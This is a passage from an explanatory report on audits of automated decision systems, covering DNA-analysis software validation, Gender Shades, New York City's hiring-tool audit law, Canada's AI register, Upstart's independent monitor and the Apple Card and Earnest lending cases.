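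ASB 018 allows this because it covers accuracy and the analyst's input in separate requirements. A laboratory can meet both by measuring accuracy with perfect inputs and separately checking that different inputs change the result. It never has to find out how often its analysts and the software together reach a wrong answer.

Unlike the invented lender, the laboratories also did not set clear limits in advance. Maryland's report gives a highest false positive rate of 1.3% and a highest false negative rate of 16%, and concludes that the software performed "as expected", but it does not state what rates would have been unacceptable. The standard requires "sufficient" studies but gives no minimum sample. To check whether repeated runs gave similar results, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors.

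One New York report acknowledges several misleading results but states that a trained analyst would notice the problem and run the software again. The laboratory did not test this claim but should have, because people in experiments often accept wrong advice from a machine.

Some of the audits may not have been independent. A memo in Colorado's report states that the software's developer submitted the summary and data for the audit. The standard is unclear about which tasks the laboratory must do itself.

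Jin and colleagues interpreted ASB 018 as permissively as they could to find out what it allows. A strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only Maryland's report includes a claim of compliance. Three of the five reports predate the standard's publication in 2020, so those laboratories cannot have been exploiting its loopholes. Their reports could still pass, which suggests that the standard required little change from existing practice.

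Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum tests, and any preliminary steps. For example, before testing the software, a laboratory would have to write down the range of samples it intends to analyse. A court could then check whether the tests covered a sample like the one in the case.

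## What companies did after audits were published

To learn whether publishing an audit changes a company's behaviour, researchers have to measure the same product before and after publication. They have made the clearest comparisons outside lending, medicine and driving. In face analysis, researchers tested the same companies' software once before and once after naming the companies. In hiring, a New York City law requires employers to publish a new audit every year, which should allow a similar comparison.

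### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 several companies sold software that labelled the person in a photograph as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Existing collections of test photographs contained few people with dark skin, and in one collection only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

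All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up about 270 of the 1,270 people. The highest error rate for this group was 34.7%, while no product mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers warned the companies privately before publishing, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. They ran the tests in May 2017 and on 19 December sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named the companies.

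In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test with the same photographs on 21 August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions. In the table, the gap is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, and the last column gives the number of days from the private warning.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) | Days to new version |
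|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |

Of the three companies, IBM responded fastest but left by far the largest gap. Release dates alone would have made it look the most successful.

Of the five dates, only the date the fault began is unknown in this case. The researchers detected the fault in May 2017 and disclosed it to the companies that winter. The companies released corrections between February and June 2018, and the second test checked them in August. The researchers took about seven months to warn the companies, longer than any company then took to release a new version.

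Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 8.7% overall and 31.4% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's rates were 6.6% and 22.5%.

### Whether publicity caused the improvement

The error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, or roughly 48 to 82 fewer mistakes among 270 people, which is too much to be explained by chance. The companies could not have trained their software on the researchers' test set, because the researchers had not shared it with them or the public. But they could have collected similar portraits, since parliaments post them online.

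The timing suggests that the audit and the private warning both contributed to the improvements. IBM released its new version about two weeks after the newspaper story, so its engineers, who knew a paper was coming, had probably started before the public knew about the problem. Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, because no company would want to be the only one that had not improved.

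The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so the products may also have been improving. Their overall error rates in 2018 were lower than those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier. The researchers also chose the two companies for specific reasons rather than at random. They picked Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because police were using its software.

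Error rates fell least for lighter-skinned men, but those rates started below 1% and had almost no room to fall, so a general upgrade would have produced the same pattern. The error rates also leave out photographs in which the software failed to find a face, so a product could lower its measured error by giving no answer for difficult photographs.

Publicity, or the expectation of it, is still the most likely reason that three competitors improved so much within months of the same warning. No one knows how much they would have improved anyway. The figures are for software from 2017 and 2018 and don't show how accurate current products are.

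### What New York's hiring law makes employers disclose

Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers that use a covered hiring tool to publish its results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. For each group, they must publish the share of applicants the tool selected or the share it scored above the median. They must also publish the group's adverse impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the rate of the highest-rated group.

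If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish that figure, but the law does not require anyone to repair the tool or stop using it (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024, *Auditing Work*).

Employers have a reason not to publish because other laws against discrimination still apply. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

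Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, for example when the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers can therefore use the same tool in ways that require only one of them to publish an audit.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

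These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, in order to comply, did not use them for New York jobs. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

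Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual American benchmark, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing good results and withholding bad ones, but it does not prove that they do.

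Some employers do publish low ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger collection, covers 116 audits published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with Wright and colleagues' count than it seems to, because an audit with twenty ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

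Even a good ratio may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 100 of the 200 applicants known to be Black, and 55% of the group it selects most often. The ratio is 50% ÷ 55% = 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced only 100 of 300 Black applicants, and the true ratio would be 0.61.

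Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that included the necessary numbers. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but that case is unrealistic because the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

Some audits contained little or no information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treated real people.

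### Why the yearly audits do not show change

Comparing yearly audits should show whether employers correct the gaps they disclose, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone without a saved copy lost access to the earlier result.

When both reports were still available, they were hard to compare. Some second audits appeared to use data from the same period as the first, while others used newer data or a mixture. The reports often did not identify the tool's version. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had repaired the tool, the employer had attracted different applicants, or the auditor had chosen different data. *Gender Shades* avoided this problem by using the same photographs both times.

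Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Vendors held much of the data, but the law placed no duty on them, so auditors had to persuade them to share it. One auditor warned that the city's guidance was loose enough for a dishonest auditor to select rows of data that gave "stellar results".

The same auditor said that clients who received bad news went through something like the stages of grief, first insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despairing, and eventually accepting the result. Some auditors offered to help clients reduce the gaps, while others thought that auditors who gave such advice were no longer independent. Either way, clients could choose to leave the gaps in place. The interviews show that the law led some companies to discuss bias internally, but not how many tools were corrected.

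### A regulator that depended on disclosure

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology company's website, reports that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference.

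DCWP had also received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators directed three correctly. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. According to the Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DCWP struggled to identify breaches when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Applicants had the same difficulty, since people who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

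DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more checks that are not prompted by complaints. Gerchick and colleagues wrote before the review that they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers that they might face stricter enforcement.

By late 2026 the city had also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026), but a study does not oblige an employer to correct a gap. The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a second state audit, which found that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

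### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Canada's federal register puts disclosures in one place, which solves one problem researchers had in New York, but it still depends on what departments choose to report. Das and colleagues note that only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in it. They could not find an entry for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but a refused visa applicant who searches for "Chinook" will find nothing.

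Even the entries for high-risk systems lack detail about officials' discretion. A border agency tool called Fuzzy Search flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. About a quarter of all entries do not specify the system's data sources.

The register is even less useful for tracking corrections. Many entries describe hoped-for benefits under "results", such as a smaller workload, and many do not mention errors or limits. A researcher checking whether a system had improved would usually have no earlier error rate for comparison. Canada's separate impact assessments could fill some of this gap, but Das and colleagues cite a study that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools.

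### The conditions that accompanied correction

Only the three face analysis companies made corrections that an outsider measured. An independent team chose which companies to test, used the same test for all of them, and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the report. Publicly naming companies is therefore likely to have more effect when they cannot choose whether to be named.

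The repeat test showed how well the companies' corrections worked. It did not cause the corrections, because all three companies had already released them, though they may have expected to be tested again. Without the repeat test, IBM's new version would have counted as a repair, and few people would have known that a gap of nearly 17 points remained.

Companies sometimes correct faults without a regulator, as they did after *Gender Shades*, but those companies' customers were software developers who could buy from a competitor. Job applicants cannot choose which tool an employer uses, and many never learn that there is one, so publicity probably puts less pressure on employers. An active regulator is therefore more important in hiring. New York's experience does not show how much difference one would make, because the city rarely looked for violations in the law's first two years.

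## Credit scoring: an outside monitor at the lender Upstart

Upstart, an American online lending platform, underwent a much deeper audit than New York's employers did. Between December 2020 and March 2024, it opened its model to an outside monitor, let the monitor publish four reports, and promised in writing to adopt the monitor's recommendations. It adopted nearly all of them but refused the one that would have required it to give up some accuracy to narrow a racial gap.

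### A complaint about colleges

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to reach borrowers with short credit histories, partly by using information about their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued in a report called "Educational Redlining" that this practice could penalise people who attended colleges that serve minority students.

The group had requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a fictional 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college. According to Relman Colfax, the law firm that later became the monitor, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

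Upstart objected that the group had used one real person's credit report for 26 requests over two and a half months. It said that changes to the model and to the credit report during that time explained about half of the price differences. The group denied that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during that period. Even Upstart's explanation leaves about half of the differences unexplained, but a few quotes for one invented borrower cannot show how the model treats Black applicants in general.

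Members of the Senate banking committee then questioned Upstart, which replied that it grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Later in 2020 it switched to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as the rest. Relman Colfax attributes these changes to the campaigners and the congressional inquiry, so outsiders with only black-box access had prompted changes to the model before the monitor began testing. Nobody measured whether the changes helped, because the monitor tested only the new version.

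The federal regulator had put little pressure on Upstart. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told the company that it did not currently intend to act against the model. Upstart agreed to send the Bureau its own fairness tests. In 2019 the Bureau published Upstart's finding that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, but did not repeat the analysis itself.

### The agreement of December 2020

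The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out the terms that this civil rights organisation and the Student Borrower Protection Center negotiated with Upstart. The monitor, Relman Colfax, would test the model, and it brought in the machine learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause.

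The monitor could demand the data and documents it needed, and source code where it judged that necessary. It had final say over the content of its reports, except that it could not publish Upstart's specific test results. The public reports therefore show that an approval ratio fell below a threshold, but not by how much.

Upstart agreed to carry out each recommendation within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue over possible discrimination by the platform while the agreement lasted. If Upstart broke its promise, the groups could end the agreement and be free to sue again, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart comply. The worst Upstart faced for refusing a recommendation was a lawsuit that the groups might not bring or might not win, so the agreement provided what Fox calls soft accountability.

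### Looking for stand-ins for race, sex and age

American law generally forbids lenders from using race or sex as a variable in a credit model, and the ban extends to close proxies. Relman Colfax describes a close proxy as a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. One example is an applicant's preferred language, which is closely tied to national origin.

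The monitor first tested whether Upstart's variables could reveal a borrower's group by training simple models to predict the group from all the variables. It then compared these predictions with random guesses based on each group's share of borrowers. The F1 scores below combine precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1.

| Characteristic | Random guesses | Linear model with Upstart's variables |
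|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor considered the improvements for race and sex too small to matter, but gave no cut-off for that judgement. Another auditor might have examined the gain of 0.10 for sex more closely. The monitor did use a fixed cut-off when it measured how well each variable alone predicted a borrower's group, and no variable exceeded it for race or sex.

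Age was different, because variables such as the year of an applicant's last degree helped to identify older borrowers. The monitor, Relman Colfax, therefore trained Upstart's model only on borrowers under 62, once with these variables and once without, and did the same for borrowers aged 62 or over. If the variables were useful only for identifying who was 62 or over, they should not improve predictions within either group. They still did, so Relman Colfax concluded that they were not merely proxies for age.

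As a precaution, it recommended that Upstart blur some of them further, and Upstart agreed. For example, a lender can treat every credit account older than ten years as exactly ten years old, which makes it harder for a model to pick out the oldest customers.

The monitor found no quantitative evidence of close proxies, but it could not rule them out because its tests examined only the input variables. A machine learning model can combine several harmless variables into something that tracks race.

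### The gap in approvals

The monitor looked for disparate impact by comparing approval rates without adjusting for credit history. Adjusting assumes that the lender must use credit history in its present form, so it can hide a gap that another model would avoid. The monitor estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gave a person with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white half weight in each group.

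The monitor searched for a better model whenever a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 and chance was an unlikely explanation. This threshold is stricter than the usual 0.80. Relman Colfax argues that the higher threshold suits automated lending, because a developer can change a model's inputs and quickly measure the effect on both accuracy and approvals. An employer that changes its interviews has a much harder time predicting the result.

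A threshold also prevents a trivial decline for one group from blocking a large improvement for another. In the firm's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If any decline disqualified a model, the lender would have to reject this one.

In data from early 2021, the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, the ratio was below 0.90 for Black applicants and above 0.90 for every other group tested. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor had often found similar gaps in other credit models, which partly supports Upstart's claim.

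The monitor also found gaps in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its threshold. Upstart later described this result more favourably than the reports do. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), an Upstart executive says the monitor "confirmed our model does not lead to pricing disparities".

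### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

There may be more than one most accurate model, because models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. A lender may therefore be able to narrow the gap between groups without losing money. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans of the same size, and 30 in each group would repay.

| Outcome | Model X, men | Model X, women | Model Y, men | Model Y, women |
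|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Refused, would repay | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Refused, would default | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Each model is right about 80 of the 100 applicants and approves 60, of whom 10 default. But the adverse impact ratio for women is 0.50 under model X and 1.00 under model Y. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model.

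Researchers call this model multiplicity. Because of it, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that lenders should be required to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. In American discrimination cases, this search has usually fallen to the person suing, who rarely has the lender's data or the means to build a rival model. The lender's developers already try many versions to improve accuracy, and could record the gap between groups for each one with little extra work.

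They accept that a search may achieve little. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, so there is little room to redistribute them. Developers also cannot know in advance which change will narrow a gap most, and a wide search takes staff time and computing power.

### The alternative that Upstart never had to adopt

The monitor searched by removing different combinations of variables from Upstart's model and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. Relman Colfax describes trying a large number of combinations, although Black and colleagues write that the monitor tried every possible one. Upstart has said that its model uses more than 1,500 variables, so trying every combination would have been impossible.

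A model with a smaller gap also had to meet five conditions before the monitor would recommend it:

1. Its accuracy could not be meaningfully worse than the current model's.
2. It had to pass the checks that a lender would normally apply to a new model.
3. It could not push another group's ratio below 0.90.
4. If another group's ratio was already below 0.90, it could not make that ratio significantly worse.
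5. It could not narrow one group's gap by becoming noticeably less accurate for another group.

Two candidate models stood out. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's error score, which covers predictions of both default and early repayment. Upstart keeps the formula secret, but a lower score means better accuracy. The monitor set a limit of 10 points above the current model's score.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
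|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point limit | Yes | No |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Estimated profit of Upstart's lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was too high. Model 2 narrowed the gap for Black applicants less than Model 4 did. When the monitor looked only at defaults, Model 2 predicted them as well as the current model did.

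The profit estimates probably make both alternatives look worse than they are. They are calculated as if the current model's predictions were exactly right, but the monitor's other tests suggested that the model predicted too many defaults.

Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished this work. Relman Colfax wrote in September 2022 that it would probably have recommended Model 2, but saw no point in recommending a variation on a model Upstart had already replaced. It had also not checked whether Model 2 met the fifth condition, so Model 2 can only be called "probably viable". The firm instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on its current model and at every future update, and adopt any alternative that met the conditions.

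### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on the first condition, specifically how to tell whether an alternative is accurate enough. Relman Colfax makes clear in its final report that the disagreement was about the method, although the press release on the end of the monitorship describes a disagreement over a model the monitor had proposed.

To estimate a model's accuracy, Upstart divides past borrowers into equal samples. It trains the model on all but one sample, measures the model's error on the remaining sample, and repeats this until it has left out each sample once. Here are invented results for a current model and an alternative with a smaller racial gap.

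| Sample left out | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The monitor's test starts with the current model, whose errors vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Dividing this by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10 points for the average. With different borrowers, the average would fall between 990 and 1,010 about 68% of the time. The alternative passes because its average of 1,005 lies inside that range.

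Upstart's test uses the differences in the last column. They hardly vary, and their average of 5 has a standard error of only about 0.45. An average 11 standard errors from zero is not due to chance, so the alternative fails the test because it is less accurate.

Both calculations are correct. Their results differ because some samples are harder to predict than others for any model. Sample 5, for example, has the highest error in both columns. This shared variation widens the monitor's range, but Upstart removes it by subtracting one model's error from the other's on each sample. Upstart's method is therefore better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it does not show whether a loss of 5 points matters.

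The monitor thought that a loss of accuracy this size usually would not make an alternative model unacceptable. Upstart had chosen its current model knowing that the error might turn out 10 points higher than the average, so it could hardly call the same error unacceptable in an alternative. Under federal guidance at the time, before the 2026 change to the disparate-impact rules, the test was also whether an alternative could "reasonably" serve the lender's need as well.

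An experiment gave the monitor some support. Two models were trained on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the model did better than the other in two of five samples. But the monitor had used data that included the 2019 loans to choose which variables to remove, which may have made the less discriminatory model look more accurate than it was.

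The monitor worried more broadly that Upstart's rule would exclude almost every alternative model. Developers tune the current model to do well on one measure, so an alternative will often do slightly worse on it. If even a tiny loss rules out an alternative, a company can run an elaborate search at every update and never change its model. Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

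Upstart replied that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy unacceptably. A traditional bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but Upstart sells predictions to lenders and investors, who can take their money elsewhere if loans perform worse than promised. Upstart also said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not verify this claim and acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart on the legal standard.

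Neither test sets a sensible limit on the loss. The monitor's range depends on how precisely someone has measured the current model. The monitor calculates that with 15 samples instead of five, the limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just pass. Upstart's test also becomes stricter as the data grow, and can eventually reject an alternative for a loss too small for any investor to notice.

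Agreeing in advance on the largest acceptable loss in accuracy or profit would be better. Some lenders already set such a limit, for example by rejecting any alternative that lowers a standard measure of accuracy by more than 5%. Upstart has a similar rule for its own updates and normally replaces a model only if the error falls by at least one point.

### What limits the search

However, a fixed limit would not settle every case. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that measured results alone can never define a less discriminatory alternative. It describes a hypothetical rule that approves exactly the people in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups among the later applicants, yet no lender could use it.

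Developers normally expose such tricks by testing a model on data it has never seen. A court may have no such data, because both sides have already seen the records. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative is reasonable, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

They also find that the size of each group and its repayment rate mathematically limit which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are possible. In the first loan example in this account, 80% of group A and 48% of group B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.60, and it could raise the ratio only by making mistakes. Real credit models are far from perfect, and Laufer and colleagues find that a model with a smaller gap exists in most reasonable settings.

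Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the best possible alternative model is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This does not excuse a company from looking for a better model, because it can improve on the one it has without finding the best. In tests on real data, Laufer and colleagues generated alternatives at random and sometimes found one that had a smaller gap on new data and was just as useful to the decision-maker.

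Black and colleagues cite the Upstart search as evidence that multiplicity works in practice. It does show that a fairly limited search for alternatives to a commercial model can find one with a smaller gap. But Model 2 had a higher error than the model it would have replaced, so it counts as equally accurate only by the monitor's test, which Upstart rejected.

### How quickly Upstart changed

The monitorship involved two complaints with very different histories.

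| Date | Grouping colleges by test scores | Lower approval rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Began | Not public | Not public, but present in early 2021 |
| Detected | By February 2020 | 2021 |
| Disclosed | February 2020 | November 2021 |
| Corrected | Later in 2020 | No correction on record by March 2024 |
| Confirmed as corrected | Nobody tested the effect | No |

The second column needs careful reading because a gap in approvals is not in itself a fault under the three-step legal test. The monitor described a probably viable alternative in September 2022. After eighteen months of discussion, the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart would have had to use it.

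Upstart did change its procedures in the meantime, though it refused the advice on when to give up some accuracy. It adopted the 0.90 threshold, the tests for proxies and the other conditions for choosing an alternative. It also developed a new search technique, in which a second model helps to find and reduce disparities in the first. Because of the cost, it planned to use this technique mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to rely on a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90.

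Upstart also offered to design a lending programme with lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, whom it would identify by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two groups declined to take part and did not say whether they thought it was a good idea.

One voluntary case cannot show how often audits lead lenders to correct their models. Upstart agreed to far more scrutiny than most companies would, but only after campaigners and senators had criticised it. A lender with more to hide would probably have refused. The case shows that a company can give outsiders enough access to build and test alternative versions of its model. That access did not settle the dispute over what the law requires. Others can use the public reports to judge each side's reasoning, but not the size of the gap.

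The case also shows that a company can easily update its model faster than an outsider can audit it. Ten months passed between the report that disclosed the approval gap and the report that described Model 2, and Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete. According to Relman Colfax, the safeguards for Upstart's confidential information made the tests much slower than they would have been inside the company or at a regulator. If the lender runs a search at every update, it avoids this delay, but someone else still has to check the results. The monitor left before checking Upstart's new technique.

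## Credit scoring: investigations, settlements and the rules behind them

Upstart risked only a lawsuit if it refused its monitor's advice. A lender under state investigation has less freedom, because the state can demand its records and take it to court. The public files from two such investigations, into the Apple Card and the student lender Earnest, are detailed enough to compare.

### The Apple Card inquiry

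Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got one and on what terms. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife. The entrepreneur also complained that customer service could not explain the difference and that new customers had to wait six months for a higher limit.

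The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) appeared sixteen months later. It records that within days of the complaints the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and that it dropped the six-month wait. The Department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It used regression, a statistical technique that can compare people with similar credit records, and found that women and men with equivalent records had similar results. It found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise.

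With so many applicants, chance probably didn't hide a large gap, but adjusting for credit records could have. Suppose a card issuer approves 80% of applicants who have a mortgage in their own name and 50% of those who don't, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women have such a mortgage, the issuer approves 68% of men and 59% of women. A regression that adjusts for mortgages finds no gap, yet the adverse impact ratio is 0.87. Upstart's monitor, which did not adjust for credit history, would have looked for a fairer model at that ratio.

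The example is realistic, because some of the couples who complained had only one spouse's name on the mortgage. The Department published no approval rates or credit limits by sex, and mentioned no search for a less discriminatory alternative in its report. Its finding is good evidence that the bank treated similar applicants alike, but weaker evidence that no other model would have been better for women.

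The Department did criticise how the bank dealt with customers. When the Department asked about people who had complained to it, the bank could explain every decision, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments, but it had not given the customers these reasons. American law requires a lender to explain a refusal, but not the credit limit or interest rate it offers to someone it accepts.

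Apple and the bank later put an explanation of the process on the card's website. In June 2020 they also launched a programme that offers some rejected applicants a card if they complete steps such as paying down debt. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had qualified.

### The Earnest settlement

Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office for $2.5 million in July 2025. It agreed to a long list of controls but denied breaking the law. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement signed in place of a lawsuit, sets out the state's allegations, which no court has ruled on.

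Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, an allegation similar to the complaint that started the Upstart case. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

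The state also criticised the human underwriters, who until 2018 could override the model on approvals and prices. Earnest had no written policy on when to override the model and no practice for recording overrides, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different results. The state alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce these decisions, which would have carried the underwriters' inconsistency into the software.

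Earnest's compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy. According to the state, the officer never received any, and Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

According to its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest stopped using the default rate on 13 September 2017 and the green-card rule on 30 June 2023. But the office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), states that the company "will" stop using them. In practice, the settlement prevents Earnest from bringing them back. It also bars the company from scoring applicants by the rank of their college.

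### The dates and what happened to the people affected

| Date | Apple Card: six-month wait | Earnest: college default rate | Earnest: green-card rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 2019 | 2015 or later | Not public |
| Detected | By 7 November 2019 | Not public | Not public |
| Disclosed | November 2019 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Corrected | November 2019 | 13 September 2017 | 30 June 2023 |
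| Confirmed as corrected | March 2021 | No test published | No test published |

The first column covers only the customer service fault, since the Department found no discrimination to correct. News coverage of some customers' complaints led the bank to change, within days, a policy it could presumably have changed at any time.

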